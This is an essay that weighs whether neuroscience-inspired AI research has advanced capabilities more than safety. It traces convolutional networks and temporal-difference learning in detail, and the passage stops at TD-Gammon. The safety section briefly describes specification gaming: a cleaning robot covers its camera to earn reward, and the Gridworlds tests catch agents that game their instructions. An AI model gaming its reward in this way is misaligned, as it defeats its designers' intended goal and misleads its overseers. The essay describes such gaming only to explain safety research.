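# Has Neuroscience-Inspired AI Research Advanced Capabilities More Than Safety?

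## The claim and how to test it

In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions, and AI researchers have gone back to the brain for ideas at intervals ever since. This work is now called NeuroAI, and it uses findings, data or methods from neuroscience to build or understand AI systems. Its supporters credit it with several of the best-known methods in AI. More recently, some of them have also recommended it to funders as a way to make AI safer. A funder who worries about powerful AI therefore has to ask whether the money would help safety more than it speeds up the rest of AI.

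Supporters of the field concede much of the historical claim. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long roadmap led from the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience, says that much of NeuroAI "has historically been focused on increasing capabilities". It proposes a turn to safety, which it calls a "promising and potentially impactful niche". The roadmap is written partly for funders and favors proposals that would help safety without adding much capability.

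The concession deserves some weight because it comes from people with good reason to speak well of NeuroAI. But it did them little harm, since a past focus on capabilities makes a turn to safety look fresh and underfunded. They also gave no count or citation for it. In their introduction, they cite one work on methods for looking inside AI systems and ten on brain-inspired defences against doctored inputs as examples of neuroscience that had already helped safety.

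### What the two fields work with

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neural network is many such units arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and training searches for good ones. The engineer runs the network on an example, measures the error as a number called the loss, L, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes each slope ∂L/∂w, working layer by layer from the output backwards.

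In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It has to find a rule for choosing actions that maximizes future reward, without being told which actions are right.

Neuroscientists record the electrical pulses of single cells with electrodes, or film thousands of cells at once using dyes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. EEG measures voltages at the scalp, and fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen. Researchers can trace the connections between neurons with electron microscopes. They also damage or silence parts of animal brains to see which functions fail. Much relevant work measures only the behaviour of people and animals, not their brains.

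The score depends on whether that last kind counts. Mineault and colleagues include purely behavioural cognitive science in neuroscience, as do many advocates of the field. A learning method that grew out of watching animals, without recording from their brains, counts as a success for neuroscience only on this wide definition.

### Capabilities and safety

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and how efficiently and generally it can do it. For safety, Mineault and colleagues use three headings from a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced that post.

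Robustness concerns how a system handles unexpected inputs. A driving system trained on clear days should slow down in fog instead of guessing. Specification concerns whether a system pursues the goal its designers intended. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt might learn to cover the camera. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tests for such failures in small simulated worlds, each with a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent that earns a high reward but a low hidden score has gamed its instructions. Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended. A hospital might want to know whether a network that detects tumours relies on the tumour itself or on a label in the corner of the scan. Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent and compute,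 is one way to find out.

Robustness and capability are hard to separate. Mineault and colleagues list "compositional representations" (ways of encoding the world in parts that can recombine) under robustness, because they help a system cope with unfamiliar situations. In their closing discussion, they also list them among the things NeuroAI has pursued for the sake of capabilities. Both classifications are reasonable, since a system that copes with the unfamiliar is safer and can also do more jobs. This is an example of spillover, where work meant for safety also raises capability, or the reverse. Spillover makes it risky to sort research by its label.

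### Why the order of arrival matters

Even a funder who values both safety and progress has reason to care about the balance between them, because of an idea called differential technology development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, derived it from the weakness of bans. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody in a world of many independent powers will probably develop it. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and potentially in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. With nanotechnology, for instance, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get the weapons.

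Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the New World could have escaped massive pandemics if vaccines had come first. Both technologies are developed in either order, but the harm comes from the period when people have ships and no vaccines.

A little algebra makes the point usable. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in year C and the protection against it in a later year S, so that people are exposed for S − C years. Now somebody funds research that brings the capability forward by x years and the protection forward by y years. The exposed period becomes

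(S − y) − (C − x) = (S − C) + (x − y)

and it shrinks only if y is greater than x. Research that advances both equally leaves the gap as long as before, which fits Bostrom's description of developments that help offence and defence alike as "neutral", at least when nobody cares which country makes them. The sum is crude: it takes one danger and one remedy at a time and treats every exposed year as equally bad. Still, it shows what the roadmap's wording leaves open. Mineault and colleagues say that NeuroAI could enhance safety "without dramatically increasing capabilities", and an undramatic x is still too large if y is smaller.

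In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. They attached two conditions, that somebody can anticipate a technology's effects and that somebody can change its timing, and judged that both are sometimes met. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), they renamed the approach but kept both conditions.

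Anticipation looks like the harder condition here. Sandberg warns that general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and tend to have both good and bad effects, and a learning method that works on almost any data is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes further and doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, while others said they are obviously dangerous. Bostrom's own paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help with other risks, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective. Nielsen has no full solution but asks for regular re-evaluation and for deeper historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences, and NeuroAI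 has a long enough history for such a survey.

### The advocates' list

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, four researchers at DeepMind, compiled the fullest version of the usual list of successes. Its main entries are these:

- Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image and combine them layer by layer, after recordings from single cells in the visual cortex.
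- Temporal-difference learning, in which an agent learns from the change between one prediction of reward and the next, after research on conditioning in animals.
- Attention, which lets a network concentrate on part of its input or memory, after the way primates shift their visual attention from place to place.
- Experience replay, which stores past experiences and trains on them again in shuffled order, after the replay of activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory.
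- Elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that mattered for an old task while the network learns a new one, after evidence that some strengthened synapses resist later change.
- Dropout, which switches off a random subset of units for each training example, after the irregular firing of real neurons.
- Networks with a separate memory store, after models of human working memory in which a central controller manages several buffers. One such network learned to find the shortest path through structures like a subway map.

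*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter list. It includes convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and the basic design of the modern computer, for which John von Neumann drew on what little people knew about brains in the 1940s. It also includes attention-based networks, but describes them as only "loosely inspired" by the brain.

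Both groups compiled their lists to argue for more such research, which they said would speed up AI progress. Hassabis and colleagues wanted neuroscience to "accelerate and guide AI research". Zador and colleagues asked for researchers trained in both fields, a shared computing platform and basic research on neural computation, so as "to accelerate progress in AI". Neither group based its argument on safety. Matthew Botvinick co-wrote both papers, and Anthony Zador, Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias co-wrote the second one and the safety roadmap. None of this makes the lists wrong, and these researchers know the material, but advocates have no particular reason to include brain findings that contributed nothing to AI, or AI methods developed without neuroscience. The psychologist Samuel Gershman has replied that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

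Hassabis and colleagues were fairly modest about how neuroscience had helped AI. They said it had rarely supplied complete solutions and had more often raised good questions and given initial leads. They also thought that AI researchers had often borrowed from neuroscience without acknowledging it. That may well be true, but it makes the influence hard to check, because work that doesn't acknowledge neuroscience may still have drawn on it.

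### Four questions for each method

To get from a list of resemblances to a judgement about funding, one can put the same questions to every entry:

1. Did a finding about the brain come first, and did it shape the method?
2. How much later would the method have come without it?
3. What capability followed?
4. What safety work followed, and did that work need the neuroscience?

The question about priority rules out mere resemblance. Two systems can arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem, so evidence of influence has to come from dates, citations and what the inventors said they were doing. Hassabis and colleagues claim that neuroscience also helps AI through what they call validation. If researchers discover that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, the engineers gain a reason to keep working on it when results disappoint. Such a finding comes too late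 to have inspired the method, but if it kept people working on it, it deserves some credit for the improvements. Giving that credit would require evidence that someone persisted because of the finding.

A method's counterfactual speed-up is how much later it would have arrived without neuroscience. Nobody can observe this, but there are clues. Sandberg notes that independent inventors sometimes reach a technology at about the same time because its preconditions are in place, while other technologies are known but go unused for long periods until somebody makes the effort. If engineers with no interest in brains were close to the same method, neuroscience probably sped it up by a few years at most. If only people who cared about brains kept working on the idea, the speed-up could be large. Any figure will be a guess, but the evidence is often good enough to distinguish a speed-up of a year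 or two from one of a couple of decades.

Neuroscience's effect on capabilities is easier to trace than its effect on safety, because people publish what their systems can do. Neuroscience deserves credit for safety work when the researchers used a brain finding, brain data or a laboratory method from neuroscience, and would have done worse without it. Thousands of people study how image-recognition networks fail, but it would be odd to credit neuroscience with their work just because research on the visual cortex inspired those networks.

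### Three readings of the claim

"NeuroAI has advanced capabilities more than safety" could describe what researchers aimed at, what their work caused, or what one more grant would cause now. People shift between these readings, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Aims are the easiest to document. Zador and colleagues point to a project by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, that mapped part of a mouse's brain specifically to produce next-generation AI algorithms. The roadmap's sentence about history is also about aims, because it describes what the field has focused on.

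The effects of research can differ from its aims in either direction. Most accounts of convolutional networks begin with the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, but they were studying how cats see, so a count based on researchers' aims would credit them with nothing under capabilities. Hassabis and colleagues proposed using neuroscientists' tools to see how artificial networks work, which belongs under assurance, but they expected those tools to become a routine part of developing better algorithms.

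A funder needs to know what one more grant would do, and history is only indirect evidence about that. Past successes may have used up the easy ideas. AI companies may already be funding whatever would raise capabilities, in which case a grant for the same work would change little, while a grant for neglected safety work could change more. A funder can also choose the project that looks safest, even if the field's average is poor. The results may also come too late to matter for either capabilities or safety. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months.

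## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

*The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) repeats the common view that convolutional networks take "direct inspiration" from the visual system. That inspiration was passed along in several steps. Two physiologists recorded from cats, a Japanese engineer built a network based on their findings, a group at Bell Labs gave a similar network a better learning method, and in 2012 three researchers in Toronto won a competition with a much larger one. How much credit the cat experiments deserve depends on what each group took from the one before.

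### From the cat to the neocognitron

For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel lowered a tungsten electrode into the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats until it picked up signals from a single cell. They shone small spots of light on the retina and marked the area where the light changed the cell's firing, which is called the cell's receptive field. Mapping one took hours, and the paper is based on thorough studies of 45 cells.

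Cells in the retina have round receptive fields, with a centre and a surrounding ring that have opposite effects on the cell. In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel found cells whose opposing regions lay side by side, often as a long strip that excited the cell between two flanks that suppressed it. Such a cell in effect detected a bar at one angle in one place, firing strongly when a bar of light lay along the exciting strip and weakly or not at all when they turned the bar across it.

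Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 303 cells as simple or complex. They called 233 of them simple because a map made with small spots predicted how the cell would respond to other shapes. The other 70, the complex cells, also needed a bar or edge at a particular angle, but its exact position within the receptive field mattered much less. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell takes its input from many simple cells with the same preferred angle and staggered positions, so that an edge at that angle anywhere in the complex cell's receptive field sets off at least one of them. They had no direct evidence of this wiring and called the scheme "obviously tentative".

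Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built the scheme into a network. His earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he fixed this by alternating layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. He grouped the S-cells into planes, in which every cell has the same pattern of input connections but covers a different part of the image. A C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small patch of a plane responds strongly, so a small shift of the image makes little difference. Further pairs of layers repeat the arrangement over larger and larger areas.

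The neocognitron learned without labels. When an S-cell responded most strongly in its neighbourhood, the training rule strengthened its active connections and made the same change to every other cell in its plane. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way. He also wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because some complex cells receive direct input from the relay station below the cortex.

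### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

Engineers now call one of Fukushima's planes a feature map. To compute it, the network slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At position (i, j) the output is

y[i, j] = f(Σₐ Σ_b w[a, b] · x[i + a, j + b] + c)

where x is the image, w is the filter, a and b run over the filter's rows and columns, and c and f are the constant and the fixed function that any unit has. This operation is convolution. Because w and c are the same at every position, the units in a map share their weights. Pooling then replaces each small block of the map with its average or its largest value, which discards some detail about exact position.

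At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun, whose early papers spell the name Le Cun, trained such a network with backpropagation. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. They placed each digit in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all, and each unit covered a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Here is how many parameters that layer needs under three kinds of wiring, with one constant for each separate set of weights:

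| Wiring | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit connects to the whole image | 2,304 × (784 + 1) | 1,808,640 |
| Each unit connects to one patch, with its own weights | 2,304 × (25 + 1) | 59,904 |
| All units in a map share their weights | 4 × (25 + 1) | 104 |

Local receptive fields cut the number of free weights about thirtyfold, and weight sharing cuts it by another factor of 576. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. A network with millions of free weights could have fitted the 9,840 training images and still failed on new digits. This one misclassified 3.4% of the test digits, and rejecting the 5.7% with the least certain classifications lowered the error on the rest to 1%. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a companion paper on the zip-code work as, to his knowledge, the earliest practical use of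 a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

More than twenty years then passed before the field had enough data and computing power. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could give five labels per photograph. Their winning entry, which averaged several versions of the network, missed the right label on 15.3% of the test photographs. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, missed it on 26.2%. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards.

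AlexNet took little that was new from neuroscience. One exception was a step that damped a unit's response when units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps were active. AlexNet's designers compared this step to inhibition between real neurons, and it lowered the error by about one percentage point. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that it did not improve their deeper networks, and it fell out of use.

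### Do the recordings contradict the networks?

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, accepts that studies of vision inspired convolutional networks, but argues that the networks contradicted the biology from the start. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings, some receptive fields had matching flanks, some had lopsided ones and some had only two regions, and their total size ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that the fields are identical, shifted copies. Gershman points out that this implausible assumption had great practical value because it let engineers share weights, so on that account they succeeded by ignoring the variation in the recordings.

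The variety of shapes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a convolutional layer contains several maps and its filters need to match only within a map. An electrode that sampled cells from many maps would also find many shapes. Hubel and Wiesel warned that the outer borders of the fields were hard to find and that the measured size might depend on the light they used. When they recorded neighbouring cells together in 1962, about a third of the recordings contained cells with the same detailed layout, usually at staggered positions. In the rest, the cells differed to varying degrees. Gershman also discusses only simple cells, but Hubel and Wiesel's explanation of complex cells requires something close to shifted copies, at least within a small region.

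But Gershman is right about the visual field as a whole, and the evidence is stronger than he suggests. He cites a 1974 study by Hubel and Wiesel which found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, and notes that Fukushima did not cite it. But Hubel and Wiesel had already written in 1962, in a paper that Fukushima did cite, that fields near the centre are smaller. A map with one filter for the entire image cannot reproduce this difference. Engineers had a good reason to leave it out, though, because a cat moves its eyes to bring an object onto the sharpest part of the retina, while a photograph can be equally sharp all over.

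Even weight sharing had some biological inspiration, from outside the cortex. In Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, Fukushima says he got the idea of sharing connections from the way severed nerve fibres regrow between the retina and the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain. Such recollections can be unreliable, but the 1980 paper does cite this regrowth in support of the sharing rule. The regrowth shows that the fibres form an orderly map again, but not that every cell applies the same filter.

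Gershman worries that the word "inspiration" becomes empty if none of the details has to carry over. One test of whether such loose inspiration counts as a contribution is whether the design would have differed if the recordings had come out differently. The neocognitron passes this test because its alternating layers follow the distinction between simple and complex cells. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes a system's physical implementation, its algorithm, and the goal of its computation. Fukushima borrowed at the level of the algorithm, which is to detect local features, tolerate small shifts, and then repeat. Le Cun and colleagues kept that plan, so the recordings deserve some credit for it, but much less for the factor of 576.

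### The route through symmetry

An engineer who had never heard of the visual cortex could have derived weight sharing in a few lines. Take a row of pixels x and a layer that computes y[i] = Σⱼ W[i, j] · x[j]. Suppose that moving the input by s places should move the output by s places and change nothing else. Ignoring the edges of the image, this requires

W[i + s, j + s] = W[i, j] for every s

Setting s = −i gives W[i, j] = W[0, j − i]. The weight depends only on the pixel's position relative to the unit, so every unit must use the same filter. This argument doesn't justify small filters or pooling. An engineer could have justified small filters by noting that nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object, and pooling by noting that handwriting varies.

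Early researchers justified weight sharing by the need to recognize a pattern anywhere in an image. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, trained a network to tell a T from a C wherever it appeared. They forced all the hidden units, each covering a 3-by-3 square, to learn the same weights because this "guarantees translation independence". Le Cun and colleagues credited weight sharing to that chapter and argued that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere. They called their design "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" but cited no recordings from brains.

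Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) applied the same idea to time in speech recognition, without appealing to the visual cortex. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, they gave the time-shifted copies of each unit equal weights so that the network would recognize the sounds "b", "d" and "g" whether they came slightly early or slightly late. The network identified 98.5% of the test sounds, compared with 93.7% for the best version of the established statistical method.

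These were not independent discoveries, however. Hinton co-wrote both the 1986 chapter and the speech paper. The chapter calls its small squares "receptive fields", and a footnote says that Fukushima had used a similar procedure. Better evidence comes from earlier work. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts found edges in photographs by applying the same tiny filters at every position. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that if a simple network's answer must stay the same under a group of transformations, the features that those transformations turn into one another can have equal weights. So images had been filtered with shared weights, and the mathematical reason for sharing them was known, more than a decade before the neocognitron.

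Engineers lacked a good way to train several layers until backpropagation became widely known in 1986. The chapter that popularized it also described weight sharing. Without Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats, somebody would still have had to think of stacking local filters and pooling. The neocognitron gave engineers a working example of both, which might have saved a few years but is unlikely to have saved twenty.

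### What the networks made possible

AlexNet's victory persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to convolutional networks, and they quickly applied them to new problems because the same design worked on almost any kind of image. In 2016 researchers at Google trained one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system that screens for the disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

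The same methods improved surveillance. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) matched pairs of face photographs with 97.35% accuracy, close to human performance. Some of its layers had local receptive fields but no weight sharing, because the eyes and mouth in an aligned photograph need different filters. The engineers did better by dropping weight sharing, the assumption that Gershman calls unbiological. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to track Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to pick out objects in drone footage, when convolutional networks were the standard tool for that job.

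Convolution has since lost its dominance. The large general-purpose vision systems of 2025 and 2026 rely mostly on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced vision transformers in 2020. These models did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. Convolution's built-in assumption about images seems to have substituted for data, and it helped most when data was scarce. Convolution is still useful on small devices. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) is a vision transformer at full size, but Meta also released compact convolutional versions. Vision transformers still use a form of weight sharing, since they process every patch with the same weights.

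### A test bed for safety

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make AlexNet and other networks mislabel a photograph. Such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, became a main subject of research on robustness, including later attempts to build defences from brain data. Convolutional networks were also the first large networks that many researchers tried to interpret, partly because a filter, or the image that excites a unit, can be displayed as a picture. Later work traced how particular units detect curves.

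This was arguably a safety benefit. Researchers met these failures in programs that labelled photographs of dogs, where mistakes did little harm, and developed methods they could later try on more powerful systems. They would have had less practice if image recognition had stayed weak until much later.

But the safety benefit consisted largely of studying a problem that the capability had made urgent. For example, nobody needed to defend neural networks that read road signs until such networks existed. The study of adversarial attacks also didn't depend on convolution. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how spammers alter messages to fool a filter in 2004, and researchers later found adversarial examples in simple linear models too. Interpretability research also improved capabilities. When Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized AlexNet's filters in 2013, they noticed flaws in the first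 layers and changed the size and spacing of the filters, which reduced the network's errors.

Convolutional networks therefore deserve some credit as a place to learn about safety, but hardly any of it passes back to neuroscience.

### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** Yes. The recordings came about twenty years before the neocognitron and shaped its local filters and its pooling. They gave much weaker support to weight sharing.
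2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** Perhaps a few years for the first trained networks. The delay to AlexNet was probably smaller, since its date depended mainly on graphics cards and labelled photographs.
3. **What capability followed?** Accurate image recognition that engineers could adapt cheaply to medicine, surveillance and weapons.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** Early research on adversarial examples and interpretability followed. It needed capable networks to study, but very little of it needed Hubel and Wiesel.

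## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Unlike convolutional networks, temporal-difference (TD) learning did not begin with recordings from a brain. Richard Sutton published the standard analysis of the algorithm in 1988, and the best-known paper matching it to dopamine recordings came out in 1997. Engineers therefore could not have derived the algorithm from the finding that dopamine cells signal surprise about rewards, although people often say they did. Hassabis and colleagues instead credit research on conditioning, which mostly measured animals' behavior rather than their brain activity.

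### From conditioning to prediction errors

In a typical conditioning experiment, a rat sees a light, then gets food, and comes to expect food whenever the light goes on. But pairing a stimulus with food isn't always enough for the rat to learn the connection. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the experimenter starts playing a sound together with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time.

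Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when they are surprised:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here Vᵢ is how strongly signal i predicts the food, λ is the strongest prediction that this amount of food can support, and ΣV is the sum of the predictions of all the signals present. The constants αᵢ and β set the speed of learning. Suppose λ is 1 and the light's prediction has already reached 1. When the sound is added, λ − ΣV is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound's prediction stays at zero.

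The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published nearly the same rule in 1960 as a way to train artificial neurons. Sutton and his supervisor, Andrew Barto, pointed out the similarity in 1981.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent when the food comes. It also fails to explain why a light that predicts food can itself act as a reward. An animal will learn to respond to a sound that comes before such a light, even if no food follows. TD learning handles both cases by comparing predictions from one moment to the next:

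δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the total future reward that the agent predicts in state s. The agent moves from s to state s′ and receives reward r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate. The prediction error δ is positive when the outcome of a step is better than the agent predicted, either because a reward arrived or because the agent predicts more future reward in the new state. The agent can therefore learn at every step, before it knows the final outcome.

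### A cue followed by juice

Suppose a cue comes on at an unpredictable time, a short wait follows, and then the animal gets one unit of juice. Let V(cue) and V(wait) start at zero, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Since nothing announces the cue, the prediction before it stays at zero. Each trial then has three errors:

- When the cue comes on, δ = V(cue) − 0.
- When the wait begins, δ = V(wait) − V(cue).
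- When the juice arrives, δ = 1 − V(wait).

In the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and its error of 1 raises V(wait) to 0.5. In the second trial, the start of the wait therefore produces an error of 0.5, which raises V(cue) to 0.25. In the third trial, the cue produces an error for the first time.

| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the start of the wait | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
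| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, the amount of juice. Learning moves the surprise to the cue, the earliest event that predicts the juice, but can't remove it because the cue itself remains unpredictable. If the experimenter withholds the juice after the tenth trial, the last error becomes 0 − V(wait), or almost −1.

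### The match with the recordings

Schultz and colleagues described the same pattern in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the cells' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

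To get this fit, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate weight for each moment after a cue, and they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how it might do so. If the brain uses TD learning in this form, the burst should also travel backward through the interval (the middle column of the table), but most early recordings showed the burst at the reward shrinking while the burst at the cue grew. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift in mice.

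Neuroscientists were skeptical at first. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that an earlier paper on the idea was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996. Barto (2019) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the recordings and their match with the algorithms revolutionized the study of reward in the brain.

### What Sutton and Barto drew on

Gershman argues that even studies of animal behaviour inspired TD learning only weakly. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with their 1990 chapter on the same subject. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm. Gershman reasons that if the experiments had strongly inspired the algorithm, Sutton and Barto should have found it in 1981. They spent the years in between working out what problem a learning agent has to solve, and then applied the answer to animals.

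But the gap was narrower than this suggests. Sutton had described learning from the change between successive predictions in 1978, and Sutton and Barto describe their 1981 model as based on TD learning. That model learned from the change in a unit's total output and did not yet separate the reward just received from the reward still to come. Sutton and Barto had separated the two by 1983, in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. So Gershman has a point about this last step, which they took while solving a control problem, but the central idea was older and came out of their work on conditioning.

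In Barto's own account, the brain plays a small part. In the late 1970s he joined a project to evaluate the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that each neuron is a hedonist, seeking a local version of pleasure and avoiding a local version of pain. This was speculation that no recordings had established. But it led Barto and Sutton to read the psychologists, and then to notice that AI researchers had mostly stopped studying trial and error. Many thought they were still studying it, but their programs learned by comparing outputs with correct answers. Sutton and Barto say that Klopf and theories of animal learning strongly influenced their early work.

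Others had developed similar methods without reference to animal learning. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that adjusted its score for a board position toward the scores of positions further ahead. In 1977 Ian Witten published the simplest TD rule as part of an adaptive controller, in work he had first submitted in 1974. Sutton and Barto found his paper only in 1981. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) listed Samuel's program among the earlier uses of such methods, said they had "remained poorly understood", and proved that in special cases they converge to the right predictions.

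There was also a mathematical route. In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied how to make a series of decisions, and showed that correct values satisfy

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where E is the average over what might happen next. Anybody who has a rough guess at V and asks how badly it violates this equation in one observed step will write down δ. But people thought of Bellman's method as a calculation that runs backward from the end of a problem, while an agent's experience runs forward, so few of them connected it with learning.

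Engineers would therefore probably have arrived at TD learning anyway. It is harder to say how soon, because hardly anyone followed up Samuel's idea in the decade after he published it, and Sutton and Barto credit Klopf more than anyone else with reviving trial-and-error learning in AI. It seems plausible that TD learning would have arrived around five years later without psychology. That speedup counts as a contribution from neuroscience only on the wide definition of the field.

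### Ideas that went from AI to the brain

Since then, the clearest borrowing has been by neuroscience from AI. Ordinary TD learning predicts average future reward. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind built an agent that predicts how likely each possible amount of future reward is, and it beat earlier agents at Atari video games. This approach is called distributional reinforcement learning.

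One way to learn such a range is to use many predictors that react differently to good and bad news. Each predictor moves by α⁺δ after a positive error and by α⁻δ after a negative one. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chances. A predictor settles where its upward and downward moves balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, V settles at 5, the average. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive prediction errors as from negative ones settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite ratio settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the predictor at 7.5 and a positive error in the one at 2.5.

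In 2020 Dabney and colleagues looked for this difference in recordings from mice that had received rewards of seven sizes. Some dopamine cells switched from reduced to increased firing at small rewards, and others only at large ones. The researchers used these differences to roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received. They probably wouldn't have known to look for this if engineers hadn't built the algorithm first.

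Researchers have also challenged the TD account of dopamine, though the TD algorithm works in computers whether or not that account is correct. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine helps animals work backward from a reward to its likely causes. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response grew with experience, whereas under a simple TD model it should stay level or shrink. Lechen Qian and colleagues, including Gershman, replied in 2025 with experiments in which a TD model fitted the dopamine signals better than Jeong's model did, provided that the TD model's states represented the animal's situation in enough detail. This condition makes the TD account harder to refute, because researchers can often make a TD model fit the data by changing its states.

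### From backgammon to language models

TD learning's first famous success came five years before the 1997 dopamine paper. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1992) used TD learning to train a neural network to evaluate backgammon positions, and the program improved by playing against itself. Barto puts its play near the level of the strongest grandmasters. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that Bellman's method would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon avoided this by focusing on the positions that came up in its games, of which it needed upwards of a million.

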